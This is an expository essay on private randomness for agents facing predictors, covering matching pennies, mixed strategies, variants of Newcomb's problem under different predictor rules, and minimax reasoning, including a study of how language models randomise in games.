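# Private randomness for agents facing predictors and adversaries

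## Agents, predictors and random choices

Matching pennies is about the simplest two-player game in which an agent loses by being predictable. Each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and then both show their coins. The first player wins $1 from the second if the coins match and loses $1 to the second if they differ. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

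Suppose the second player is an agent and the first is a predictor, meaning anyone or anything that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. The predictor wins if the choices match, so it plays whatever it expects the agent to play. An agent that always plays heads will lose $1 every round once the predictor has noticed. So will an agent that alternates heads and tails or follows a more elaborate rule, if the predictor can work out the rule. Thinking one step further ("it expects heads, so this time tails") doesn't help, because a predictor that can follow this reasoning will expect tails.

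The agent can avoid losing money on average by flipping a fair coin where the predictor cannot see it and playing whatever comes up. The pennies then match half the time, whatever the predictor does, so the agent's average payoff is ½ × $1 − ½ × $1 = 0. This is the most that the agent can guarantee itself against any opponent, which game theorists call the maximin value. *Dicey Games* (2026), a paper on players who share sources of randomness, expresses the same guarantee as a probability of winning, which is ½ for the best strategy.

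*Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004), a textbook chapter, works out the payoffs when the coin is biased. If the agent plays heads with probability q, a predictor that plays heads gains $1 with probability q and loses $1 with probability 1 − q, an average of 2q − 1 dollars a round. Playing tails averages 1 − 2q. If the predictor knows the agent plays heads 60 percent of the time, the bias costs the agent 20 cents a round on average, or about $200 over a thousand rounds. A 51/49 bias costs 2 cents a round. The predictor must play heads every round to collect the full 20 cents. If it copied the agent's frequencies and played heads in only 60 percent of rounds, the coins would match 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) and it would gain only 4 cents a round.

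### The mix and the draw

"Always heads" is a pure strategy, a plan that fixes one action for each situation. A mixed strategy, or mix for short, is the set of probabilities with which the agent chooses among its actions, such as 60 percent heads and 40 percent tails. The draw is the action the random bits determine on one occasion.

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, since whoever is losing would rather switch. It has exactly one equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Osborne shows why there is no other. If the agent leaned towards heads, the predictor's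 best response would be to always choose heads. The agent's best response would then be to always choose tails, so leaning towards heads cannot be part of an equilibrium.

In this equilibrium, the predictor plays half and half, so the agent does equally well with heads, tails or any mix of the two. Osborne points out that in a game with two players and two actions each, a true mix is never the only best response. So an agent that is sure its opponent is guessing at random gains nothing by flipping a coin. The reason to flip one is that an opponent could exploit an agent that didn't.

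Playing heads half the time doesn't protect an agent whose individual choices can be predicted. Osborne notes that the half-and-half equilibrium also describes a population in which nobody randomises: half the people always play heads, the other half always play tails, and players are drawn at random. An opponent who meets a stranger from this population does no better than against a fair coin, but a predictor that recognises the player wins every round.

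Random choices help an agent against a predictor because the predictor does not know how they will turn out. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), a study of algorithms for games on graphs, similarly treats randomness in games as an abstraction for missing information, in line with the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's view of probability. On this reading, saying that a player chooses between two actions with probability ½ each means that the other players have no way of knowing which action the player will take, or even which is more likely. Private random bits are random bits that the predictor cannot see or forecast when it acts. Whether bits are private therefore depends on the observer. If the agent flips a coin behind a screen, an opponent in front of the screen cannot see the result, but an accomplice standing behind the screen can.

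An agent needs private bits to keep its draw secret, but its mix can be public. It can announce that it will flip a fair coin and play the result, and still average $0 a round, because a predictor that knows only the mix can do no better than bet on the likelier action, and here both are equally likely. If the predictor sees the coin before playing, the agent loses $1 a round, even though the coin is still fair. Revealing the draw after both players have played does no harm, as long as it doesn't help the predictor guess the next one.

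An agent can therefore fail by picking a bad mix or by carrying out a good one badly. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) separated these two failures in experiments on six language models. The first experiment used a lopsided version of matching pennies. In one variant, a row player earned $80 for matching on an action called Top, $20 for matching on Bottom and $10 for failing to match. In equilibrium the row player plays each action half the time, despite the larger prize for Top, because any lean would give the opponent a sure reply. Models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies in this variant. Similarly, 96 percent of human subjects chose Top in the earlier study that Foster built on. An opponent who predicted this choice would play Bottom, leaving the row player with $10.

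In the second experiment, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told each model what probabilities to use. Without a tool, no model followed them reliably. A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 sharply improved their performance, but most models were still exploitable when they returned to the game with the tool. External randomness can help an agent carry out a mixed strategy, but it doesn't help an agent that has chosen the wrong probabilities or sees no need to randomize.

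The game results show that choices can be evenly split and still be predictable. When the two matches had equal prizes, the models chose each action about half the time, as expected in equilibrium. But Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and its choices split evenly only because Foster had designed the prompts to list each action first half the time. An opponent who knew the order could have predicted every one of Gemma 4's choices.

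### Newcomb's problem

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has nothing to win, unlike the predictor in matching pennies, which is an adversary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits the problem to the physicist William Newcomb; the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

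| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates the average payoffs for a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxers average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while two-boxers average 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. By this calculation, one-boxing comes out ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

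The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now will change that. Whatever the predictor did, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, as each column of the table shows.

The two arguments correspond to two theories of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) writes this as the act *a* with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility U in cases where the act A is *a*. Most one-boxers have a full box in front of them, so EDT favours taking one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. This is the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if an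 outside intervention set the act to *a* and left everything upstream of it unchanged. No such intervention would move money into or out of the opaque box, so CDT favours taking both boxes.

One-boxers often point out that they end up richer. Defenders of CDT accept this and reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality, since a one-boxer who gets a million could have had a million and a thousand. Many of them also grant that someone who expected to face the problem would do well to develop a disposition to one-box beforehand. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and Sjölander also finds no agreement on which theory captures rational behaviour.

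Private bits matter to this dispute because EDT's argument depends on the choice being evidence about the forecast. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair, private coin, the result is not evidence about what is in the opaque box, so the agent no longer has reason to hope for "one box" as a sign that the million dollars is there. Nozick blocked this move by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise.

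### How predictors predict

So far we have described the predictor only by its success rate. How well a coin flip works against it depends heavily on how the predictor achieves that rate.

Some predictors use statistics about similar people. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, then predicts that she will take both boxes because nearly all such students do. This method requires only records of how people in various categories have chosen before. Neal argues that such methods could in practice be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices, though not nearly perfect.

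Other predictors reason about the particular agent. If a predictor can establish that the agent follows CDT and understands the problem, it can deduce that the agent will take both boxes without consulting any records. People often do the same, with varying success, when they consider what a rival is likely to think of next.

A predictor may also run a copy of the agent and watch what the copy does. Neal thinks that only this method could predict a human almost perfectly, and that it may be beyond any possible technology. He adds that an agent facing such a predictor cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Because it might be the copy, its choice could help determine what goes into the box, so he argues that even CDT recommends one-boxing. Computer programs are much easier to copy. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2018) study players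 that are small computing circuits, each able to simulate any strategy the other might use.

If an agent chooses by flipping a private coin, a predictor that reasons about the agent can at best work out the probability of each action. Records of similar agents that also flip coins give only the frequencies of past choices. A predictor might instead run a perfect copy of the agent. If the copy uses fresh random bits, its choice is a second draw from the same probabilities, which for a fair coin matches the agent's choice only half the time. If the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, one run of the copy matches its choice 52 percent of the time, while always betting on the likelier action is right 60 percent of the time. But if the predictor can give the copy the same random bits that the agent will use, the copy makes the same choice as the agent, and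 the coin gives no protection.

How far an agent can rely on private randomness thus turns on three questions:

- **What does the predictor see?** It may know the agent's mix, its code, the bits themselves, or only that the agent intends to randomise, and a problem that leaves this open may have no definite answer.
- **What should the agent then do?** It needs the right mix for the game at hand, and it needs to know whether a coin is worth what it costs, in money or in the trust of people who would rather be able to predict it.
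- **Can computed bits replace truly random ones?** A fair coin in every one of n rounds uses up n random bits, as Budinich and Fortnow note, whereas a pseudorandom generator can stretch a short secret seed into a long string that passes for random, though only with observers whose computing power is limited.

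## Stating what Newcomb's predictor can see

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem covers what happens if the predictor expects the agent to take one box and if it expects the agent to take both. It doesn't specify whether the predictor puts the million dollars in the opaque box when it knows that the agent plans to flip a coin but not how the coin will land. Depending on which rule the problem's author adds for this case, the same coin flip can earn the agent slightly more than one-boxing or leave it with almost nothing.

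Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. A certain one-boxer has p = 1, a certain two-boxer has p = 0, and anything in between is a mix. Let f be the probability that the opaque box is full. The agent gets the contents of the opaque box whatever it does, and it gets another $1,000 whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected payoff in dollars is therefore

1,000,000 × f + 1,000 × (1 − p).

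A rule for treating randomisers amounts to a rule for how f depends on p. Here are four:

- (a) The threshold rule: the predictor works out p and fills the box if p is greater than ½. It bets, in other words, on the likelier choice.
- (b) The proportional rule: the predictor works out p and fills the box with probability p, using random bits of its own.
- (c) The visible-draw rule: the predictor knows how the agent's coin will land, and fills the box if the coin will tell the agent to take one box.
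- (d) The penalty rule: the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to randomise at all.

The table gives the agent's expected payoff under each rule, assuming that the predictor makes no mistakes about p.

| Rule | p = 0 | p = 0.51 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Threshold | $1,000 | $1,000,490 | $1,000,000 |
| (b) Proportional | $1,000 | $510,490 | $1,000,000 |
| (c) Visible draw | $1,000 | $510,490 | $1,000,000 |
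| (d) Penalty | $1,000 | $490 | $1,000,000 |

Within each outer column, the payoff is the same under every rule, so anyone who considers only certain one-boxers and certain two-boxers doesn't have to choose among the rules. The payoffs in the middle column differ by up to a million dollars.

The proportional rule comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, in which he warns readers against trying to escape the problem by flipping a coin. Under his rule f equals p, so the payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Each extra percentage point of p adds $9,990, so the best choice is p = 1, which returns the agent to the original puzzle.

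In this calculation, f changes with p. This matches EDT, which treats an agent's choice of p as evidence about what the predictor did. CDT treats f as settled by the time the agent chooses, so raising p by a percentage point doesn't change what is in the box and gives up an average of $10 of the $1,000. CDT therefore recommends p = 0 under the proportional rule, just as it recommends two-boxing in the original problem. Neal also observes that the rule leads EDT to p = 1 and CDT to p = 0, which preserves the point of the problem.

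CDT and EDT disagree here only because the agent chooses after the prediction. Neal insists that the agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, because earlier deliberation could influence the prediction. If the agent instead had to set p on a machine before the predictor arrived, and the machine later made the choice, the setting would help cause what goes into the box, so CDT would agree with EDT. Both would recommend p = 1 under rules (b), (c) and (d), and a p slightly above ½ under the threshold rule.

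### A hidden draw and a visible one with the same average

Rules (b) and (c) pay the same on average, even though the agent's draw is private under the proportional rule and known to the predictor in advance under the visible-draw rule. The results on individual occasions are quite different. At p = 0.51, the chances are as follows:

| What happens | Agent gets | Proportional rule | Visible-draw rule |
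|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, which is full | $1,000,000 | 26.01% | 51% |
| Takes both, opaque box full | $1,001,000 | 24.99% | 0% |
| Takes one box, which is empty | $0 | 24.99% | 0% |
| Takes both, opaque box empty | $1,000 | 24.01% | 49% |

The averages agree because the payoff is the sum of two amounts, the contents of the opaque box and the $1,000 that the agent may take. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the two amounts are correlated. Under both rules, the opaque box is full 51 percent of the time, which adds $510,000 to the average, and the agent takes the extra $1,000 49 percent of the time, which adds $490. Letting the predictor see the draw changes only how often a full box coincides with each choice.

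The equality depends on the payoffs being a simple sum and on the agent caring only about its average winnings. An agent desperate to avoid leaving with nothing would much prefer the visible-draw rule, under which that never happens, to the proportional rule, under which it happens a quarter of the time. In most games against a predictor, whether it can see the draw is decisive, though Newcomb's payoffs happen to make the average winnings the same either way. In matching pennies, for example, where the payoff depends on whether the two choices match, an opponent that sees the coin wins every round.

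The difference does affect the predictor's accuracy. At p = 0.51, a predictor using the visible-draw rule is always right, while one using the proportional rule is right with probability 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002.

### How to beat a threshold

Under the threshold rule, an agent with private random bits can earn more on average than one that always one-boxes. Suppose it flips two coins that the predictor can't foresee, and takes both boxes only if both land tails. The probability p that it one-boxes is then 0.75, so the predictor predicts one-boxing and fills the opaque box. The agent gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.75 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.25, an average of $1,000,250.

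The agent can earn more by bringing p closer to ½. Its average payoff is $1,000,000 plus $1,000 × (1 − p), which approaches $1,000,500 but never reaches it, because at exactly p = ½ the predictor leaves the box empty and the average falls to $500. It is therefore sensible to keep p slightly above ½. An agent that aims for 0.51 gives up $10 compared with the limit, but its coin can be off by almost a full percentage point without bringing p down to the threshold.

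The trick also works against a predictor that makes random mistakes. Suppose the predictor does the opposite of what it intended 1 percent of the time. An agent that always one-boxes then averages $990,000, and the agent with two coins averages $990,250. Even if the predictor makes this mistake 49.9 percent of the time, the averages are $501,000 and $501,250. The advantage is always $1,000 multiplied by the chance of picking it up, because the coins don't change how often the box is full.

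A gain of $500 on a million is small, but it shows that one-boxing for certain isn't the best policy in every version of the problem. Randomizing also damages the predictor's record. If an agent takes one box 51 percent of the time, a predictor that expects one-boxing will be wrong 49 percent of the time. If many agents played this way, the predictor would lose the impressive record that makes the problem interesting, and later agents would have less reason to trust it.

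### The limit on a predictor's accuracy

No predictor can avoid this damage as long as the agent's bits are private. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability g. It can base g on anything it knows, including the agent's code and the exact value of p. But since it can't see or foresee the bits, its forecast is independent of the draw. It is right if it forecasts one-boxing and the agent one-boxes, or if it forecasts two-boxing and the agent two-boxes, so its chance of being right is

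gp + (1 − g)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + g(2p − 1).

If p is above ½, the predictor's accuracy grows with g, so it does best with g = 1 and is right with probability p. If p is below ½, it does best with g = 0 and is right with probability 1 − p. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed max(p, 1 − p), which is 50 percent for a fair coin and 75 percent for the agent with two coins. More computing power or a better theory of the agent can bring the predictor up to this limit but not past it.

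A perfect predictor therefore needs either an agent that doesn't randomise or access to the agent's random bits. A problem that stipulates perfect prediction and also gives the agent a private coin contradicts itself. If the problem stipulates 99 percent accuracy for a particular agent, and the predictor can't see the draw, that agent can't use any p between 0.01 and 0.99.

The ceiling also limits how many of a predictor's past subjects can have randomised. Suppose a predictor has been right 99 percent of the time and is known to have no access to anyone's coin. It would have been wrong about half the time on subjects who flipped fair coins, so at most 2 percent of its subjects can have done so. An agent told only that the predictor was right 99 percent of the time can't tell whether hardly anyone randomised or whether the predictor could see the coins, and its own coin would be useful only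 in the first case.

Of the two rules, only the threshold rule reaches the ceiling. Against the agent with two coins, a predictor using the proportional rule is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, compared with 0.75 for the threshold rule. But the proportional rule removes the incentive to randomise, because an agent that lowers p loses far more from the opaque box than it gains from the transparent one. A predictor therefore has reason to use the threshold rule if it cares about its accuracy, even though agents can exploit that rule, and the proportional rule if it wants agents to one-box.

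### Predicting a draw and foreseeing it

The word "predict" can refer to two abilities, and the ceiling depends on which one the predictor has. Someone can predict that a loaded coin will probably land heads without foreseeing how a particular toss will land. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) likewise distinguishes predictors that foresee the act resulting from a mixed decision from those that know only the probabilities the agent assigned to its acts.

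Plommer's example is a game show with two opaque boxes, A and B, one of which contains $100. The contestant may open one box, and opening A earns an extra $10 whatever is inside. The host tries to put the $100 in the box that the contestant won't open. Suppose first that he knows only the contestant's probabilities. Plommer has him put the money in B if the contestant's chance of opening A is above 11/20, and in A if it is below. At exactly 11/20, he puts the money in A with probability 9/20 and in B otherwise. A contestant who opens A with probability 11/20 then expects $55, because box A is worth 9/20 × $100 + $10 = $55 on average and box B is worth 11/20 × $100 = $55.

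Suppose that the host foresees which box the contestant will actually open. The $100 is never in that box. The same mix earns $10 in 11 cases out of 20 and nothing in the rest, an average of $5.50. Opening A every time would earn $10, so against this host using the coin lowers the contestant's average winnings by $4.50.

Plommer argues that some decision theorists got such cases wrong by computing the value of a mix as the weighted average of the values of its parts. He explains the error with a bet on pets. An animal shelter will send you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and a coin toss decides whether both are cats or both are dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. A friend proposes a package in which you must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Averaging the two fair bets makes the package look fair, but you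 are certain to lose, because the coin toss that decides which bet you make also decides its outcome.

A coin protects an agent against a predictor only if nothing links the coin to the predictor's action. If the predictor foresees how the coin will land, the agent is in the position of the person betting on Tim. Plommer reads the story of Death in Damascus as such a case, because Death's appointment book infallibly lists where each victim will be, and a man who could hide his coin from Death would escape half the time.

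A predictor can foresee a draw most easily when the bits already exist, for example in a file that the predictor has read. It can also foresee a draw that follows from facts it knows. Neal notes that a predictor that simulates a person's thoughts in detail would also have to simulate the person's surroundings, and might in doing so correctly simulate a coin flip. Basing the choice on a fact that one could work out from memory but hasn't yet may fail for the same reason. Neal adds that if the agent were an AI on an ordinary digital computer, in an artificial environment with no outside input, the predictor could copy the AI's state, run the copy on a faster machine and predict the choice perfectly. Any "random" numbers computed inside that environment would come out the same in the copy.

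Bits from quantum events would be harder to foresee. In the discussion under his post, Aaronson tells a reader who thinks quantum randomness dissolves the problem that the predictor only needs to calculate the probabilities of the agent's choices. That is true under the proportional rule, which uses only p. Probabilities would not be enough in a version where the predictor is always right about what a randomising agent does, and Aaronson concedes to another reader that a predictor can't forecast a coin flip with complete accuracy. He also allows that quantum mechanics may prevent the predictor from learning the state of the agent's brain at all, because the no-cloning theorem forbids perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. Neal thinks it is an open empirical question whether a coarser copy would be good enough.

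### What the agent learns from its own mix

An agent usually knows its own mix, and this knowledge can tell it what is in the box. Neal works out the consequences by stating two conditions that he thinks Newcomb's problem normally has to meet. His condition (i) is about the predictor's record as an outside observer would see it: the predictor is right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take two. His condition (k) is about the agent's own beliefs. Nothing that the agent knows while deliberating should rationally change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given the choice it makes. Neal writes this as

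Pr(C | A₁ & B) = Pr(C | A₂ & B) = R,

where C means that the prediction is correct, A₁ and A₂ are taking one box and taking two, and B is everything relevant that the agent knows. Condition (k) is what allows an agent to plug the predictor's general record into its own EDT calculation.

Randomising can break condition (k) while leaving condition (i) intact. Neal imagines a population in which everyone randomises. Half the people take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can always tell which group someone is in but can't foresee anyone's draw. It predicts one-boxing for the 0.8 group and two-boxing for the 0.2 group, and is right 80 percent of the time, which is the ceiling. Four-fifths of the people who take one box come from the 0.8 group, so the predictor is right about 80 percent of them. The same is true of two-boxers, so condition (i)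 holds with R = 0.8.

Someone in the 0.8 group who knows her own mix can deduce that the predictor expected her to one-box and that the box is full. The prediction was certainly right if her coin selects one box and certainly wrong if it selects both. Her two probabilities are thus 1 and 0, where condition (k) requires 0.8 and 0.8. Only her overall estimate matches the record, since 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Neal therefore proposes a weaker condition (k'), Pr(C | B) = R, which randomising agents can meet. It requires the agent's estimate of the predictor's accuracy to equal R before she knows which choice she will make.

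The change reverses EDT's recommendation. With R = 0.8 and condition (k) in force, one-boxing is worth $800,000 on average and two-boxing $201,000, so EDT recommends one box. For the woman in the 0.8 group, one box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000. Because she knows her mix, the act itself gives her no evidence about what is in the boxes, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

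This creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to beat the threshold rule. Suppose the agent chooses p = 0.51 and its coin lands on "one box". The agent knows that the opaque box is full, and neither theory gives it a reason to follow the coin and leave $1,000 behind. But if it is the sort of agent that ignores the coin, its real probability of one-boxing was 0 all along, and a predictor that understood this left the box empty. To collect the extra money, the agent has to be unable or unwilling to override the coin, for instance because it has handed the choice to a machine. Plommer raises the related worry that any mixed decision must end in a definite act, which the agent may regret once it sees what it is.

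### Predictors that run several simulations

A predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts may do so unreliably, so Neal asks what happens if it runs several simulations and predicts the majority choice. For simplicity, he supposes three simulations that differ only in the result of deliberate randomising. The real agent and each simulated one independently take one box with the same probability p, and the agent knows how the predictor works.

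The predictor fills the box if at least two of the three simulations take one box. There are three ways for exactly two to do so, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three do so with probability p³. The chance that the box is full is therefore

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real agent's expected payoff in dollars is

u = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p).

To find the best p, Neal sets the derivative of u to zero, which gives 6,000,000p(1 − p) = 1,000. The payoff is highest at p = 0.999833, where it is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always one-boxing. The agent should therefore take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The occasional extra $1,000 adds about 17 cents on average, while the small risk that two or more simulations choose both boxes and leave the real box empty costs about 8 cents.

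Neal also checks that the agent would want to stick to this probability while deliberating. The agent can't tell whether it is the real one or one of the three simulations, so it thinks it has a ¼ chance of being real. If it is real, taking one box loses $1,000. If it is simulated, its choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), and in that case taking one box gains the real agent $1,000,000. (Neal assumes that a simulated agent would want the real one to do well.) The expected advantage of taking one box is

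−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

This expression is zero at the same p as before. At a slightly higher p, the others would disagree less often, the expression would be negative, and the agent would want to take both boxes more often. At a slightly lower p, it would want to do so less often. EDT and CDT agree here because once the agent knows the mix that all its copies use, it learns nothing more about their draws from its own. Neal takes the result as evidence against the idea that the real agent and its simulations are a single person who must always choose alike.

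Eight cents is negligible, but the same set-up produces both the proportional and threshold rules. A predictor that runs one simulation with fresh random bits fills the box with probability p, which is the proportional rule. A predictor that takes the majority of a very large number of simulations almost always identifies the likelier choice, which is the threshold rule. A predictor that runs three simulations is much closer to the proportional rule. Against it, the agent with two coins, which gained $250 against a true threshold, finds the box full only 84 percent of the time and averages $844,000, $156,000 less than it would get by always one-boxing. At p = 0.51, the predictor would need about 10,000 simulations for the majority to favour one box 98 percent of the time. Before an agent tries to beat a predictor by one-boxing only slightly more often than not, it should know how precisely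 the predictor can estimate p.

### Whether punishing randomisers is fair

Nozick set out the penalty rule in the first endnote of his 1969 paper, for agents that randomise consciously. He had in mind both coin tosses and methods such as deciding by the colour of the next object one sees. The rule makes randomising pointless. At p = 0.51 the agent averages $490, less than the $1,000 that an agent certain to two-box gets.

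Neal considers this an unmotivated restriction. He writes that everyone would find it odd if the predictor left the box empty whenever the agent's deliberations involved logarithms. He finds it similarly odd to rule out randomising, which people commonly do in games. He adds that the issue can usually be set aside, because agents in the standard problem have no reason to randomise. That is true under the proportional and visible-draw rules, where some non-random choice is always at least as good as any mix, but not under the threshold rule, where mixing earns the agent extra money.

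The comparison with logarithms relies on a common idea of what makes a decision problem fair. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *fair problem class* defines a fair problem as one in which an agent's payoff depends only on its choices and policies, not directly on the algorithm that produces them. Paying $10 to anyone who chooses X is fair, but paying only agents that choose X because it comes first in the alphabet is unfair, since an agent that chose X to get the money would receive nothing. A ban on logarithms is unfair in the same way, because two agents could be certain to make the same choices and still get different payoffs.

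The penalty rule is harder to classify. If an agent's policy includes its probabilities, then a rule that leaves the box empty whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1 passes the test because, like the threshold rule, it depends only on the policy and not on how the agent thinks. Nozick's wording is closer to the logarithm case, since it singles out conscious randomising. Under that wording, an agent that flips a coin but would take one box however it landed is certain to one-box, yet it gets the million only if the predictor doesn't count the flip as randomising.

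Another reply to Neal doesn't depend on definitions. An agent with a radioactive source on its desk may have access to numbers that nobody can foresee. But whether it consults the source, and whether it lets the numbers settle the matter, follows from its character or code like any other decision. A predictor that can forecast whether the agent will take one box can presumably also forecast whether it will use the source, even if it can't forecast the numbers. On this view, the penalty rule requires no strange powers. The predictor only has to know that the agent will randomise, while under the proportional rule it also has to know the probabilities.

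A predictor that can only run the agent and watch what it does can still come close to the penalty rule. Suppose it runs the agent ten times with fresh bits and fills the box only if all ten runs take one box. An agent with p = 0.51 passes this test about once in 840 attempts, but an agent with p = 0.999 passes 99 percent of the time. No finite number of runs would reliably catch every agent that randomises very rarely, so the predictor has to look at how the agent works to apply the penalty exactly.

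Neal points out that a person's choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil lead happens to break. If such accidents give everyone a tiny chance of choosing differently, a strict penalty for any p between 0 and 1 would leave the box empty for all human beings. Nozick's word "consciously" avoids this problem, but it makes the payoff depend on how the agent decides. The predictor could also avoid it by ignoring any mix within, say, one percentage point of certainty. With that tolerance, an agent could two-box 1 percent of the time and gain $10 on average, which is a small version of the threshold trick.

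On balance, Neal's charge of unfairness succeeds against a penalty for the act of flipping a coin, but not against a penalty for having an uncertain choice. His complaint that the restriction is unmotivated is stronger. Nozick adopted the restriction to keep attention on the conflict between two certain choices, but the proportional rule also does this, without treating randomisers as a special case. An author who prefers the penalty rule can use it, but should state it as one of the rules of the game, because an agent that doesn't know about it could lose a million dollars by trying for an extra $500.

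### A checklist for stating the problem

Anyone who sets up a Newcomb problem for agents that might randomise should specify the following:

1. What the predictor has when it fills the box: statistics about similar agents, the agent's code, its mix, or its random bits.
2. When the agent's random bits come into existence, and whether the predictor can read, copy or compute them before it acts.
3. The chance f that the box is full for every value of p, including p = ½.
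4. When the agent fixes p, and whether it can overrule the draw afterwards.
5. Which accuracy the stated figure refers to: an average over past agents, a separate figure for each choice, or the accuracy this agent should expect given everything it knows. If the bits are private, the figure for an agent with a known mix can't exceed max(p, 1 − p).
6. If there is a penalty for randomising, what counts as randomising and how much accidental variation the predictor tolerates.

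In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has only the agent's code. It runs the code once with fresh random bits, fills the box if that run takes one box, and seals the box either way. The agent then draws its own bits from a physical source the predictor has never had access to, and a machine carries out the draw. The probability f that the box is filled therefore equals the probability p that the agent takes one box, for every mix. There is no penalty for randomizing, and the predictor is right with probability p² + (1 − p)².

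## Finding the best mix against an opponent who models the agent

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has nothing at stake, so the problem's author has to specify how it treats each mix. In a zero-sum game the payoffs settle this. An opponent that knows the agent's mix will choose the reply that costs the agent most, so the agent can judge each mix by its worst case. With two actions the calculation takes four steps:

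1. Write down the agent's payoff for every pair of actions.
2. Let p be the probability of the agent's first action, and work out its average payoff against each of the opponent's actions as a formula in p.
3. For each p, take the lowest of these averages.
4. Choose the p that makes this lowest average as high as possible. The resulting average is the maximin value.

Suppose a guard can protect only one of two sites, which are worth 3 and 1. An attacker picks a site and takes its value if it is unguarded. The guard's losses are:

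| | Attacker picks site 1 | Attacker picks site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard protects site 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guard protects site 2 | 3 | 0 |

If the guard protects site 1 with probability p, it loses 3(1 − p) on average when the attacker picks site 1 and p when the attacker picks site 2. Raising p lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving 3(1 − p) = p gives p = ¾. The guard then loses 0.75 on average whichever site the attacker picks, so the maximin value is −0.75. For sites worth a and b, the same steps give p = a/(a + b) and an average loss of ab/(a + b).

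The best mix doesn't always make the averages equal. If a guard at site 1 stops only half of the attacks there, the average loss from an attack on site 1 is 3(1 − p) + 1.5p, which falls to its minimum of 1.5 at p = 1. The average loss from an attack on site 2 is never more than 1, so the guard should always protect site 1 and doesn't need random bits. In games with more actions, linear programming finds the probabilities that give the largest v for which the agent averages at least v against each of the opponent's actions.

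All this assumes that the attacker knows the mix but not the draw. An attacker that sees the draw goes to the unprotected site. A guard that always protects site 1 then loses 1 per attack, while a guard that uses the ¾ mix loses 1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A guard whose draws are visible should therefore always protect site 1.

If the attacker sees the draw with probability s and otherwise knows only the mix, the average loss from the ¾ mix is 0.75 + 0.75s. This is less than a certain loss of 1 only if the attacker sees fewer than a third of the draws.

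### Why the mix can be public

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that announcing the right mix costs a player nothing in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use his minimax theorem as a lemma. In symbols,

max over σ of min over b of u(σ, b) = min over τ of max over a of u(a, τ),

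where u is the agent's average payoff, σ and τ are the agent's and the opponent's mixes, and a and b are their actions. On the left, the agent announces its mix and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent announces first and the agent picks its best reply. The theorem states that the agent does equally well in both cases.

In the example, the attacker's best mix is to attack site 1 a quarter of the time. The guard's average loss is then ¾ × 1 = 0.75 if it protects site 1 and ¼ × 3 = 0.75 if it protects site 2. Against this attacker, the guard can't get its average loss below 0.75 even by keeping its mix secret.

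The theorem doesn't hold if the players can't mix. The guard loses 1 if it must announce its site first, but nothing if the attacker must announce its target first. The same gap appears if the first player mixes but reveals its draw before the other chooses.

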